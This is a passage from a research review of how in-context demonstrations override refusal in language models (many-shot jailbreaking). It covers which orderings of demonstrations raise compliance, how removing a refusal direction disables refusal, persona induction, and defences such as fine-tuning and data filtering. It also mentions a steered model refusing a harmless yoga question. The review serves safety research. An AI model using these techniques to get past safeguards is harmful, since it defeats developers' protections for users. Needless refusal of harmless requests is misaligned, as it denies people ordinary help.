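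They tested the model on four sets of prompts and measured how the logarithm of the negative log-likelihood changed each time the number of demonstrations doubled. This slope reflects the exponent, and it is negative when demonstrations make a bad reply more likely. For insults, the slope went from −0.013 before training to +0.001 after. It also flattened on all three sets of harmful requests and remained clearly negative on only one, at −0.011.

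The replies changed accordingly. The table gives the share of replies that Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged appropriate at the longest prompts tested. These prompts had 28 demonstrations for the third set of harmful requests and 48 for the others. The second and third sets came from sources not used for the training data.

| Test set | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, first set | 56% | 98% |
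| Harmful requests, second set | 71% | 99% |
| Harmful requests, third set | 79% | 96% |
| Insults | 4% | 100% |

Ackerman and Panickssery also tested a defence that needs no training, in which the company hosting the model removes from a user's text any markers that separate the turns of a conversation. This made at least 99% of replies appropriate on the three harmful sets, but only 27% on insults.

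Fine-tuning showed little sign of damaging ordinary in-context learning. The model could infer from up to 64 examples how to turn strings of ones and zeros into strings of "odds" and "evens" as well after training as before. It refused fewer harmless requests that look dangerous, and its score on a standard test of conversation hardly changed, from 7.85 to 7.73 out of 10. The only clear drawback appeared in long, ordinary chats. When Claude compared replies from the two versions side by side, it preferred the original model's 53% of the time and the fine-tuned model's 22%. Ackerman and Panickssery attribute this to a change in style, since judges who saw one reply at a time found both versions equally appropriate.

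### Whether the flat slope means that learning stopped

A lower prior can also flatten a curve over a limited range, so the flat slope may not mean that the model has stopped learning from harmful demonstrations. With the invented values from the table of parameters, the negative log-likelihood falls from 2.3 without demonstrations to 0.3 after 48 when the prior odds are 1:1,000. When the odds are 1:1,000,000, it falls only to 2.2 after 48 demonstrations but reaches 0.2 after 100. A researcher who stopped at 48 would think that training had prevented the model from learning, when it had only lowered the prior.

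Ackerman and Panickssery tested only up to 48 demonstrations, and they had trained on prompts at least that long. Anil and colleagues ran a harder test, training on up to ten demonstrations and testing on up to thirty. On the set where the slope stayed negative, Ackerman and Panickssery project that harmful replies would begin at about 256 demonstrations, or 32,000 tokens. The same Llama model can read prompts that long, since Chen and colleagues gave it 256 demonstrations when they tested the appended refusal.

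A lower prior cannot explain everything, however. On the second set of harmful requests, the slope after training was +0.010, with a margin of error of 0.001, so each doubling of the number of demonstrations made a harmful reply slightly less likely. Under the Bayesian law, demonstrations of a task can have little effect, but they cannot make that task less likely. The model seems to have learned to treat a long run of harmful answers as a reason to refuse. If so, training changed how it uses demonstrations as well as its prior.

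If so, the protection depends on the model recognising that the demonstrations are harmful. This would explain why it could still learn the task with ones and zeros, which looks nothing like a harmful conversation. But that task doesn't conflict with any of the model's habits, so flipped labels would be a stricter test. If the fine-tuned model followed flipped labels as readily as it did before fine-tuning, that would show the training had blocked harmful demonstrations without making the model generally more resistant to demonstrations that conflict with its habits.

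Ackerman and Panickssery explain differently why their results conflict with those of Anil and colleagues. They had varied the markers between turns in their training data, and they say that without this variety the fine-tuned model did not generalise beyond its training set. This explanation is plausible, but the longer training prompts and the different model could also have mattered, and no experiment has varied these one at a time.

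According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta had already used this kind of training, fine-tuning its models on safe replies that follow unsafe demonstrations. The Llama 3.1 model that Ackerman and Panickssery started from and the Instruct model in Arora and colleagues' comparison both belong to the Llama 3 family. If both received this training, it did not stop either from giving harmful replies in long prompts, so the choice of examples evidently matters a great deal.

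### Leaving knowledge out of pretraining

Fine-tuning works on a model that already has the knowledge to answer harmful requests, but developers could instead try to keep that knowledge out. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, after filtering out text related to dangerous biology. A list of key terms flagged about 8% of the pretraining documents. The strictest filter removed every flagged document, while a milder version used a classifier to keep the harmless ones in the last stage of training.

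The test used multiple-choice questions about biology that is not dangerous in itself but is associated with dangerous knowledge. When the models could not compare the answer options side by side, those trained on filtered data scored no better than chance. Their scores on other subjects did not suffer. They also resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text about the missing material. Earlier defences, applied after pretraining, had failed within a few hundred steps.

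O'Brien and colleagues also tested demonstrations by putting 16 other questions and their answers in the prompt. The filtered models still answered less accurately than the unfiltered one, which is expected if demonstrations call up knowledge but do not supply it. Circuit breaking, a rival method, was an even stronger defence in this test. It trains a model so that harmful text no longer produces the usual hidden states, which disrupts whatever the model would have done with that text.

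A prompt can supply the facts that filtering removed from the training data. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models the relevant abstract with each question. The filtered models did well, because they could still use facts given in the prompt. Models with circuit breaking mostly failed even when given the answer, so the two methods cover different weaknesses. But fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, while it did not affect the filtered models. None of the defences withstood fine-tuning on the relevant text combined with a passage that contained the answer.

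How much the passages matter depends on who has access to them. O'Brien and colleagues argue that if a model can find a dangerous passage with a search tool, a person could probably find it too, so the model adds little. They also see a use for this property, since a company could give trusted users access to a database of sensitive material and withhold it from everyone else.

Filtering seems to work on knowledge but not on willingness to answer, which is the more important limit for refusal. Two other groups filtered toxic and otherwise harmful text out of pretraining data and found that, after safety fine-tuning, their models were sometimes easier to manipulate with prompts than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues tested models from one of these groups and found that demonstrations could still make them comply. They suggest that filtering can remove knowledge of a science because that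 knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of documents, whereas trying to comply with a request takes no precise knowledge.

Demonstrations could therefore still override refusal training in a filtered model, but its answers would be wrong wherever they depended on the missing facts. O'Brien and colleagues could not observe this in their models, which had no instruction tuning and so had not learned to refuse. Testing it would require adding refusal training to a filtered model and scoring separately whether it answered and whether the answer was correct.

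## What a model infers from examples of compliance

An example in which an assistant answers a harmful request shows that the assistant answers requests, that it answers harmful ones, and perhaps what kind of character it has. If a prompt contains only such examples, we cannot tell which of these a model picks up, because every example conveys all of them.

### Mixing harmless and harmful examples

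Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, separated the first two by mixing harmful compliance demonstrations with benign ones, in which the assistant answers a harmless request. Write N_h for the number of harmful demonstrations and N_b for the number of benign ones. They tested three hypotheses about what determines how often a model then answers a new harmful request:

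| Hypothesis | Compliance depends on | Effect of adding benign examples |
|---|---|---|
| Total count | N_b + N_h | The same as adding harmful ones |
| Harmful count | N_h only | None |
| Joint count | N_b and N_h separately | Compliance rises (amplification) or falls (dilution) |

The demonstrations appeared as earlier turns of a conversation, normally with the benign ones first, followed by one of 1,404 harmful requests from three standard test sets. Each request was run twice, with a new random draw of demonstrations each time, for 2,808 replies per condition. The classifier WildGuard judged whether a reply was a refusal, and everything else counted as compliance, including safe partial answers, which are not override in the strict sense. These answers may partly explain why the four models "complied" with 10% to 34% of the requests without any demonstrations.

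To test the total-count hypothesis, Dai and Patel used six totals between 4 and 128 demonstrations and varied the harmful share of each from none to all. If only the total mattered, compliance would not change with the harmful share. In Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3.1-32B and Gemma-4-31B, compliance generally rose as that share increased, and a chi-squared test rejected the hypothesis at every total.

For GPT-OSS-20B, the conclusion depends on the choice of benign examples. Although the model rarely complied whatever the mixture, the test rejected the hypothesis at four of the six totals when the benign requests came from ordinary chats. It rejected the hypothesis at none of them when the benign requests were harmless rewrites of the harmful ones, with the same sentence structure.

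### What benign examples do

Next, they fixed the number of harmful demonstrations at 8, 16 or 32, added benign ones, and fitted the equation

log-odds of compliance = β₀ + β₁ × log(N_h + 1) + β₂ × log(N_b + 1)

A β₂ of zero supports the harmful-count hypothesis, a positive value means amplification, and a negative value means dilution. Assuming natural logarithms, the last column of the table converts β₂ into the effect of 32 benign examples on the odds of compliance.

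| Model | Compliance without demonstrations | β₂ | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.8% | −0.178 | 0.54 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 22.4% | −0.201 | 0.50 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 15.7% | −0.012 | 0.96 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 10.3% | +0.032 | 1.12 |

In Gemma, 32 benign examples would lower a compliance rate of 50% to about 33%. The effects in Llama and Gemma are far larger than chance would explain. The effect in OLMo is not significant (p = 0.11), and the sample is large enough to rule out anything but a small effect. In GPT-OSS, benign examples slightly increase compliance (p = 0.011), but they would raise a rate of 10% by only about one percentage point.

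For Llama, mixing in benign examples reverses the usual effect of harmful demonstrations. With 16 harmful and 48 benign examples in random order, it complied with 15.8% of requests, compared with 33.8% when it saw no demonstrations. The benign examples must therefore do more than weaken the harmful ones, since weakening them completely would only return the rate to 33.8%. Dai and Patel suggest that benign examples reinforce the persona of a helpful and harmless assistant.

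The failure of the total-count hypothesis is unsurprising. Dilution is less expected, because a cautious assistant and an unrestricted one would both answer harmless questions, so those answers should not help distinguish between them.

### Where in training the effect disappears

OLMo's developers released checkpoints from each stage of its fine-tuning, so Dai and Patel could see at which stage benign examples stopped increasing harmful compliance. After supervised fine-tuning, β₂ was +0.092, meaning that 32 benign examples multiplied the odds of harmful compliance by about 1.4. After DPO, β₂ was −0.011. The reported p-values imply that this drop is about ten times its standard error. Reinforcement learning lowered compliance further but barely changed β₂, which was −0.012 afterward.

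A lower prior on complying would change β₀ but not β₂. Besides shifting that prior, this stage of post-training changed what a benign example counts as evidence for. The first checkpoint seems to treat any answered question as weak evidence that the assistant answers everything, and the later checkpoints do not.

It is uncertain how far this generalises, because the evidence comes from one model family. The DPO stage also introduced both new training data and a new method, and either could be responsible. Protection against harmful examples also depends on β₁, the weight of the harmful examples, and a change in β₂ does not imply a change in β₁. Dai and Patel leave open whether the model's internal representations of cooperating and of complying with harmful requests have become separate.

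### Copying the form of a reply

Demonstrations also teach a format, so a model might comply only because it copies how the demonstrated replies begin. Dai and Patel tested this by starting every demonstrated reply with the same words, either a neutral label or a phrase agreeing to help. They used 64 demonstrations, half of them harmful.

Llama copied the neutral label in 86.9% of its refusals. It copied the agreeing phrase in 51.5% of them, so about half of its refusals opened by agreeing to help. Gemma copied the agreeing phrase in 52.1% of the replies that complied but in only 0.1% of its refusals. OLMo fell between Llama and Gemma, and GPT-OSS almost always gave a standard refusal.

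When only a quarter of the demonstrations were harmful, Llama still copied the neutral label at least 86% of the time, but its compliance, measured without the label, was 10.5 points lower than with no demonstrations. Copying the form of a reply is therefore not enough to override refusal in this model. The form can still affect compliance, though. The agreeing phrase raised compliance by 9 to 16 points in Llama and OLMo and lowered it by 19 to 23 points in Gemma.

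Dai and Patel conclude that refusal in Gemma overrides any formatting the model has picked up from the prompt. A simpler explanation is that Gemma's refusals begin with stock words, which leave no room for another opening. Checking whether the refusals copy other features of the demonstrations, such as their length or layout, would help to decide between the two explanations.

### Later examples count for more

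Dai and Patel also rearranged 32 harmful and 32 benign demonstrations. Llama, OLMo and Gemma complied most when the harmful ones came last, less when the order was alternating or random, and least when the harmful ones came first or sat between two blocks of benign ones. The gap in compliance between the harmful-last and harmful-first orders was about 35 points in Gemma, 19 in Llama and 13 in OLMo. Order had little effect on GPT-OSS's compliance.

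The two lowest-ranked orders gave nearly identical results, although 32 benign examples follow the harmful ones in one and only 16 in the other. Most of the drop in the harmful examples' influence evidently occurs within the first 16 examples that follow them. The last example does not decide the outcome by itself, since the alternating order also ends with a benign example but ranks above both.

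With 48 harmful examples and 16 benign ones, the alternating order even beat harmful-last in Gemma, by 72.5% to 68.3%. This is less surprising given that the benign examples run out halfway through the alternating prompt, so its second half contains only harmful ones.

These results conflict with a simple Bayesian learner, which would make the same prediction whatever the order of the examples. A gap of 35 percentage points means that Gemma's odds differed by a factor of at least 4.3. Data are exchangeable when their order carries no information. Falck and colleagues argue that the usual set-up for demonstrations assumes exchangeability, and that for independent examples from one source, a predictor is Bayesian if and only if it treats them as exchangeable.

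Chlon and colleagues reply that sensitivity to order makes predictions less accurate but does not refute the Bayesian account as an approximation. They prove that the average excess loss of predictions made from single orders equals the excess loss of the order-averaged prediction plus a penalty that is never negative. The penalty can be small. Suppose the right prediction is 50%, and two orders of the same examples give 67.5% and 32.5%. The average is right, and using a single order adds only about 0.09 bits of loss per prediction. That may be negligible for a forecaster, but average loss is a poor measure for a safety team, because the model sees one order at a time and the team has to worry about the worst one.

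A better defence of the Bayesian account is that the turns of a conversation are not exchangeable. Someone who was unhelpful an hour ago and is helpful now will probably stay helpful, so a learner that allows for such changes should give recent turns more weight. Gupta and colleagues found the same discounting of older evidence with coin flips. The order effects therefore rule out a learner that assumes the assistant never changes, but not every Bayesian learner.

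They also affect how to read β₂, because the regression data came from prompts that put the benign examples first, furthest from the request, where they should have the least effect. Dilution in Llama and Gemma might be stronger if the benign examples came later.

### Why the harmful share cannot decide the question

The failure of the total-count hypothesis does not support the conclusion that models learn a rule about which requests to answer. Changing the harmful share also changes the inputs, and under Pan and colleagues' definition, a model that only recognises tasks can still use the inputs.

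Suppose a model distinguishes two kinds of conversation: ordinary ones, where 5% of requests are harmful, and ones with an unrestricted assistant, where 80% are. (The numbers are invented.) Each harmful request is then 16 times as probable in the second kind, and each harmless one is 4.75 times as probable in the first. Harmless requests would therefore lower the odds of an unrestricted assistant, and with them the rate of harmful compliance. This dilution would come from recognition alone, since the requests would produce it before the model processed any answers.

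It would also explain why all three sources of benign examples gave the same trends. Dai and Patel used ordinary chats, safety-related but harmless questions, and the rewrites of the harmful requests. They conclude that the harmfulness of the demonstrated request matters, not its topic or style. But every harmful request in their prompts also has a harmful answer, so the design cannot separate the effect of the request from the effect of answering it.

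### Permuting which requests get answers

A cleaner test would keep the same requests and the same number of refusals, and change only which requests get answers. A researcher could take 32 requests that a model normally refuses, half on subject A and half on subject B, and write both an answer and a refusal for each. Every prompt would include all 32 requests, with 16 answered and 16 refused. In one version the assistant answers everything on A and refuses everything on B, in another it does the reverse, and in a third it answers a random half of the requests on each subject. The researcher would then test the model on new requests about both subjects.

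Because later examples count for more, the sequence of answers and refusals should be the same in every version, with only the requests moving between positions. The table shows invented rates of answering that would fit each account:

| Assistant in the prompt answers | Recognition only: A, B | Learning: A, B |
|---|---|---|
| Only A | 30%, 30% | 50%, 10% |
| Only B | 30%, 30% | 10%, 50% |
| A random half of each | 30%, 30% | 30%, 30% |

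A suitable measure of selectivity is A minus B in each of the first two rows, with the difference between those two results then halved. It is 0 points under recognition and 40 under learning. If the model were more willing to discuss A in general, that preference would appear in both rows and cancel out.

The pair of subjects should be arbitrary. If one were harmful and the other harmless, a model could simply recognize the pattern of an ordinary safe assistant, which it already knows well. To avoid filling prompts with harmful text, the researcher could first train a model to decline requests about two harmless subjects, such as chess and astronomy, though these refusals might be weaker than real ones.

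Answers are hard to permute exactly because each has to fit its request, whereas a label such as "positive" can be moved to another review unchanged. A prompt in which the assistant answers only questions on A contains detailed text on A, which might help the model answer more of them whether or not it has learned a rule. Having the assistant state in one word whether it will help would allow an exact permutation, but the experiment would then measure a stated decision instead of an answer.

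A null result could mean that 32 examples were too few, so the researcher would need to test with more. A positive result would show that the model can use the pairing, but when every request in the prompt gets an answer, the model might still only be recognising a familiar behaviour.

### Inferring a character

If dilution works through the model's inference about who is speaking, examples should be able to change that inference even when they contain no harmful behaviour. Berczi, Kim and colleagues showed this in February 2026, in *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, using questions and answers about biographical facts such as Hitler's birthplace and favourite music. Each fact was harmless, and none identified him on its own.

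After about six facts, Llama 3.3 70B identified as Hitler half the time when asked for its name, parents or birthplace. The rate rose along the S-shaped curve of Bigelow and colleagues. The model's average alignment score fell from about 92 to about 53 out of 100 on five unrelated questions, on topics such as gender roles, and from about 91 to 74 on a broader set of 38 questions.

Kim, Berczi and Ududec extended the experiment to nine personas and thirteen models, and found that it took 3 to 10 facts for the models to adopt the persona in half of their replies. Whether the models misbehaved depended on who the facts described. Facts about harmless figures led to almost no misalignment, but when the facts described harmful figures, the models voiced those figures' characteristic views on unrelated questions up to 80% of the time.

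Such sharp shifts seem to need a well-known character. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) gave Llama 3.3 70B facts about ten historical figures and five invented types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. On average, it adopted the persona in 10% of replies after six facts, 25% after ten and 50% after 32. The average combines rates of 80–100% for more famous characters with zero for some obscure ones. Berczi and colleagues also tried lists of German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names from an earlier fine-tuning study, but up to 90 examples produced essentially no change of persona.

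All this looks like task recognition, because the demonstrations work when the model has already learned a matching character in pretraining. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) makes the connection explicit by treating each persona as a task with its own task vector, and the model's belief as a set of weights on those vectors.

Another experiment by Berczi and colleagues, however, points to learning, and it comes close to a permutation test. They mixed equal numbers of Hitler facts and ordinary assistant answers, and put formatting tags around one kind only. When the tags were on the Hitler facts, the model answered tagged questions as Hitler nearly every time and untagged ones mostly as the ordinary assistant. Moving the tags to the assistant's answers reversed the pattern. The two prompts contained the same facts and the same number of tags,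 so the model must have used the link between the tags and the persona. Pretraining is very unlikely to have contained that rule, so the model apparently recognised the characters and learned from the prompt when to play each one.

Tags can also stop counter-evidence from working. Berczi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to adopt the Hitler persona only for tagged questions, then put ordinary assistant answers in its prompt. Tagged answers reduced the rate at which the model identified as Hitler on tagged questions from 60% to zero, but untagged answers raised it to 72%. If refusal training behaves similarly, harmless examples might protect a model only when they resemble the context of the harmful request.

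*I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes* (2025) reports that models infer a persona from yes-or-no answers to nonsensical questions and act on it when they face questions about safety. The nonsensical questions were the same for every persona and unrelated in meaning to the misbehaviour, so only the answers could have indicated the persona. This shows that the outputs matter, but it does not show that their pairing with the questions matters unless each persona gave equal numbers of yes and no answers.

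### Playing a part

A reader of Berczi and colleagues' report tried a similar set-up, and the model's output often included a remark that someone seemed to be describing a person. The researchers replied that they had seen this too and that inducing a persona with examples is "largely role-play".

Sturgeon and colleagues trained a probe to tell true statements from false ones by the model's hidden states. They applied it to false statements that a historical figure would have believed and to false statements that the figure would have rejected. Darwin, for example, would have believed that an ether transmits light.

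After 32 facts, the probe's scores had fallen for both kinds of statement, but by 0.88 less for the believed statements. Much of this gap had little to do with the particular person, since facts from the lives of other figures produced a gap of 0.67 and neutral encyclopaedia text produced one of 0.33. Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that in-context examples change what a model says but change little of what it represents as true. However, such probes may partly track how plausible a statement sounds.

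It is disputed how far this separates examples from training. *Personascope: Measuring How Deeply LLMs Adopt Personas*, a later paper by the same group (Berczi, Kim and colleagues), reports that in models that readily accept personas, a two-sentence system prompt produced personas at least as deep as fine-tuning did. A reader objected that other work had found large differences between the two under adversarial questioning.

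If override is also role-play, that would fit the idea that refusal training leaves other characters available for a prompt to select. The answers would be no safer, because harmful instructions given in character contain the same information as sincere ones.

### When narrow examples change unrelated answers

Emergent misalignment occurs when a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to misbehave on unrelated questions. Afonin and colleagues found that examples in the prompt can have the same effect. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines whether reading the harmful text is enough or whether the model must take it as behaviour to continue.

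One experiment gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of reckless advice, on finance or extreme sports, and then asked it 64 other questions. The same advice appeared either as an assistant's earlier answers or as documents to consult. Presenting it as earlier answers raised the rate of misaligned replies by 30.0 percentage points for finance and 31.6 for sports. With documents, the rate stayed below 1%. The gap remained after every question related to money, physical risk, medicine or crime was removed, and human judges who did not know how the advice had been presented confirmed it.

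Further controls tested the harmful content and the request to follow it separately. Gemini gave misaligned replies to 54.3% of the questions when asked to follow the pattern in harmful documents. It gave none when asked to follow safe documents of the same length, and almost none when it saw harmful documents without the request. Liu and colleagues accept that ordinary instruction following could explain this, since following bad examples should lead to bad behaviour.

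The result still matters for how to model evidence from demonstrations. The log-odds formula assigns each example a strength, but the same words can have a large effect or almost none depending on whose behaviour they seem to record. Models also differ in what they treat as a record of their own behaviour. Asked to continue harmful text, Gemini complied about as often when a software tool had returned the text as when it appeared in an assistant's past answers. Grok 4.1 continued past answers in up to 35.2% of cases and tool results in fewer than 2%.

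Several models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5, showed no gap. A set of open Qwen and Mistral models showed no consistent gap with up to 128 examples, and mostly refused or became incoherent. In Gemini, the finance effect was strongest with two to eight examples and weakened in longer prompts, as refusals increased. If evidence accumulated steadily with each example, the effect should have grown instead. A long run of reckless advice may become a reason to refuse, as a long run of harmful answers seems to have done after Ackerman and Panickssery's fine-tuning.

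### Examples under a system prompt

In deployed systems, demonstrations usually follow a system prompt, which contains the developer's instructions on how the model should behave. Wang, Yang and colleagues compared two kinds of system prompt in *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026). A role prompt tells the model that it is a safe assistant, and a task prompt tells it that its task is to give safe replies. They added three demonstrations, either harmless questions with answers or harmful requests with refusals, and tried six known attacks on each model.

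They report that demonstrations make role prompts safer, by about 2 points on average, and task prompts less safe, by 6.6 or 8.7 points. They give a Bayesian explanation for the gain, in which examples of a safe assistant raise the probability the model assigns to being one. They propose that the loss occurs because the examples draw attention away from the instructions.

The contrast is weaker than these averages suggest, because the role-prompt averages leave out a reasoning model that the task-prompt averages include. Recalculating both from the individual results on the test set AdvBench gives these changes in the share of safe replies:

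| Prompt and models | Harmless examples | Refusal examples |
|---|---|---|
| Role prompt, four ordinary models | +1.4 | +2.2 |
| Role prompt, with the reasoning model | +0.1 | −0.9 |
| Task prompt, four ordinary models | −7.0 | −6.9 |
| Task prompt, with the reasoning model | −6.6 | −8.7 |

Across all four of Wang and colleagues' test sets, the average change was slightly negative even for role prompts, and results varied widely between models. Much of the loss with task prompts came from one model, Qwen-7B-Chat, which dropped by 21.2 points when harmless examples were added. For these models, the evidence that examples hurt task prompts is fairly good, but the evidence that they help role prompts is weak. Wang and colleagues also tested only one wording of each kind of prompt and no more than three examples, and they did not measure attention, so both explanations remain guesses.

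The reasoning model, Qwen3-8B in its thinking mode, became less safe in all four combinations. Refusal examples reduced its safety most, by 13.2 and 15.9 points. This seems hard to reconcile with Chen and colleagues' finding that a single appended refusal protected their models so well. One difference is that the refusals here came before the attack instead of after it.

A system prompt can also specify how a model should treat the examples. Liu and colleagues added a system message that marked the harmful text as untrusted evidence and left the user's message unchanged. Without the system message, Gemini gave misaligned replies to between 40.0% and 56.2% of questions, depending on the subject and on how the prompt asked for the pattern to continue. Gemini gave no misaligned replies with the message in place, across four conditions of 105 replies each. The message changed both where the text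 appeared to come from and which instructions took priority, so the experiment cannot show which change mattered. Liu and colleagues also did not test the message against attacks designed to get round it.

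## How refusal is represented and what demonstrations do to it

When examples of compliance override refusal, the model's hidden states must differ from those it has when it refuses. Researchers have learned a good deal about how hidden states represent refusal and how safety fine-tuning produces it, but they have done much less to measure how demonstrations affect it.

### A direction that controls refusal

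Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, saved the hidden states at the end of each prompt, and computed

refusal direction = average state on harmful instructions − average state on harmless ones

Each layer and position gives its own candidate, so they kept the one that best controlled refusal on other instructions while changing little else.

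Suppose hidden states had only two numbers and averaged (5, 2) on harmful instructions and (1, 2) on harmless ones. The refusal direction would be the difference, (4, 0). Removing it sets the first number to zero on every prompt, so the model can no longer use that number to distinguish harmful instructions from harmless ones. Adding it to the average harmless state gives (5, 2), the average harmful state.

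Removing the direction throughout the network largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it at a single layer made them refuse harmless ones. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying that yoga can be dangerous. Removing the direction had little effect on other abilities. In the largest model of each family, scores on tests of knowledge, science and mathematics changed by at most 1.5 points, though scores on a test of truthfulness fell by 1.0 to 3.5.

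It is less clear what the direction represents. Harmful instructions differ from harmless ones in their content as well as in the replies they get, and Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that the direction could represent harm or danger instead of refusal. The yoga reply is consistent with that reading. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) isolates refusal more closely by comparing prompts that a model refused with prompts that it did not, in Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of multilingual safety, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found one direction for harmfulness at the end of the instruction and a separate one for refusal in the tokens after it. Some attacks suppressed refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful.

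Refusal also depends on more than this direction. With the direction removed, Llama 2 7B gave harmful replies to 79.9% of another set of requests when it had no system prompt, but to only 22.6% with its default one. For Llama 2 70B, the figures were 62.9% and 4.4%. Text in the prompt could evidently still prevent harmful replies from these models through some other mechanism, although the Qwen models showed no such effect.

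### More than one direction

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used gradient descent to find directions that increased refusal when added, reduced it when removed, and left replies to harmless requests unchanged. They found cones of such directions in every Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 model they tested. A cone contains every combination of a few perpendicular directions with no negative weights. The cones had up to five dimensions, although a larger share of the directions were weak in cones with more dimensions.

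Perpendicular directions can still affect each other. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed a direction perpendicular to the original refusal direction, the original one also became weaker in later layers, because each layer mixes its inputs. They therefore also required that removing one direction not change how strongly the other appears at any layer. Several directions met this requirement, and in Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more of them together disabled refusal more often than removing the original direction did. All the directions came from a search with the same target replies, so a wider search might find others.

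*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) finds a different direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal. Refusals on safety grounds resemble one another more than they resemble refusals of requests that are unclear or beyond the model's abilities. Yet steering along any of the directions produced much the same trade-off between refusing and refusing too much. The paper's explanation is that all the refusals share a core set of features, while features specific to each category shape the style of the reply.

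These results qualify the claim that a single direction controls refusal. A model can have several refusal directions, yet removing one can still stop it from refusing.

### What safety fine-tuning changes

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) examined how DPO makes GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019, less toxic. The second part of each transformer layer consists of neurons, and each neuron adds a fixed vector to the hidden state in proportion to how active it is. They identified the 128 neurons whose vectors pushed most strongly towards toxic words. They then trained the model with DPO on pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations, which reduced its toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208 on prompts chosen to elicit toxic text.

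DPO hardly changed the weights and left the toxic vectors in place. Small changes across earlier layers shifted the hidden state away from the region that activates the neurons that write these vectors. Making just seven of these neurons easier to activate brought the toxicity score back to 0.458, so DPO had bypassed the toxic behaviour without removing it.

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, agree that the weights barely change but dispute the role of the toxic neurons. They set 256 toxic neurons in the pre-DPO models to their post-DPO activity. This reproduced 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 medium, 17% in Mistral-7B and about 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. The rest came from small shifts across all the neurons. Slightly more than half of the neurons shifted away from toxicity, and transferring their shifts to the pre-DPO models reproduced at least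 85% of the effect in every model.

The two results are compatible because a few neurons may be enough to restore toxicity even if suppressing them did little to reduce it. However, neither study concerns refusal, since the models only continued text.

In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on an artificial language in which each input combines an operation with an object. Whether an input is safe depends on the combination, much as "design" is safe with a bicycle and unsafe with a bomb. They fine-tuned the models to answer unsafe combinations with a single token that stood for a refusal. They repeated several of the analyses on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B.

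Fine-tuning separated the hidden states of safe and unsafe inputs into two clusters, and more effective methods moved the clusters further apart. Fine-tuning also stretched the unsafe cluster along one direction, which then accounted for about 62% of that cluster's variance, compared with 12% for the main direction of the safe cluster. This is consistent with the finding that one direction can control refusal.

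The change in the weights was small and acted mainly on unsafe inputs. Suppose an input's hidden state is a pair of numbers and the change responds only to the second. A safe input at (3, 0) passes through unchanged, while an unsafe one at (3, 2) is pushed towards refusal. An unsafe input disguised to land at (3, 0.1) gets almost no push. Successful attacks in the artificial language worked in much the same way, as their hidden states resembled those of safe inputs and the new weights barely affected them.

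*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) disputes how separate these changes are from the rest of the model, and cites earlier findings that freezing the weights that matter most for safety does not keep a model safe during later fine-tuning. Jain and colleagues may therefore have found a change that fine-tuning reliably makes without finding everything that safety depends on.

### Safety in the first few tokens

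Safety fine-tuning may also change a base model's output probabilities mainly over the first few tokens of a reply, which *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), by Qi and colleagues, calls shallow safety alignment. Even an unaligned model will usually continue a reply that begins "I cannot" as a refusal, so training may only need to change the opening. In line with this, making refusal openings more likely in an unaligned model made it about as safe as an aligned one. But if a reply begins another way, the training has little effect on what follows.

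Later work mostly accepts this finding and tries to use it or to repair the weakness it describes. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) describes defences that protect the first few tokens, either during further fine-tuning or while the model writes. *ShallowDefend* (2026), which still describes current models as shallow, has the model assess the request and record a decision before it replies. This spreads the difference between the aligned and unaligned models across the assessment.

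*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) takes a partly written reply and inserts the marker that normally opens an assistant's turn. The model's hidden state at that marker shows whether the reply is harmful, and the signal gets clearer the further the reply has gone. A model can thus represent harm well past the first few tokens and still go on writing, so its safety may be shallow only in behaviour.

Shallow alignment should make refusal easier to override, because demonstrations would only have to change how the reply begins. But in Dai and Patel's experiments, Llama often copied an agreeing phrase and then refused anyway, so changing the beginning is not enough for every model.

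### A gate or a choice between behaviours

Refusal could relate to in-context learning in two ways. In the gate picture, the model infers the task from the prompt, such as answering a question in a certain format, and a separate mechanism then blocks the answer if the request is harmful. In the selection picture, refusing is itself one of the behaviours the context selects among, and each demonstration of compliance raises the odds of answering. The added weights that Jain and colleagues found resemble a gate, while the log-odds formula, in which steering acts like a change of prior, describes selection.

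A gate that looked only at the new request would never let demonstrations override refusal. Since override does occur, such a gate must be fallible. The demonstrations might fool it by making the request look less harmful, or outweigh it by strengthening the pull towards answering until an undiminished refusal signal no longer stops the reply. These possibilities predict different changes in the hidden states at the new request:

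| As harmful demonstrations accumulate | Harm signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| The gate is fooled | Falls | Falls |
| The gate is outweighed | Steady | Steady |
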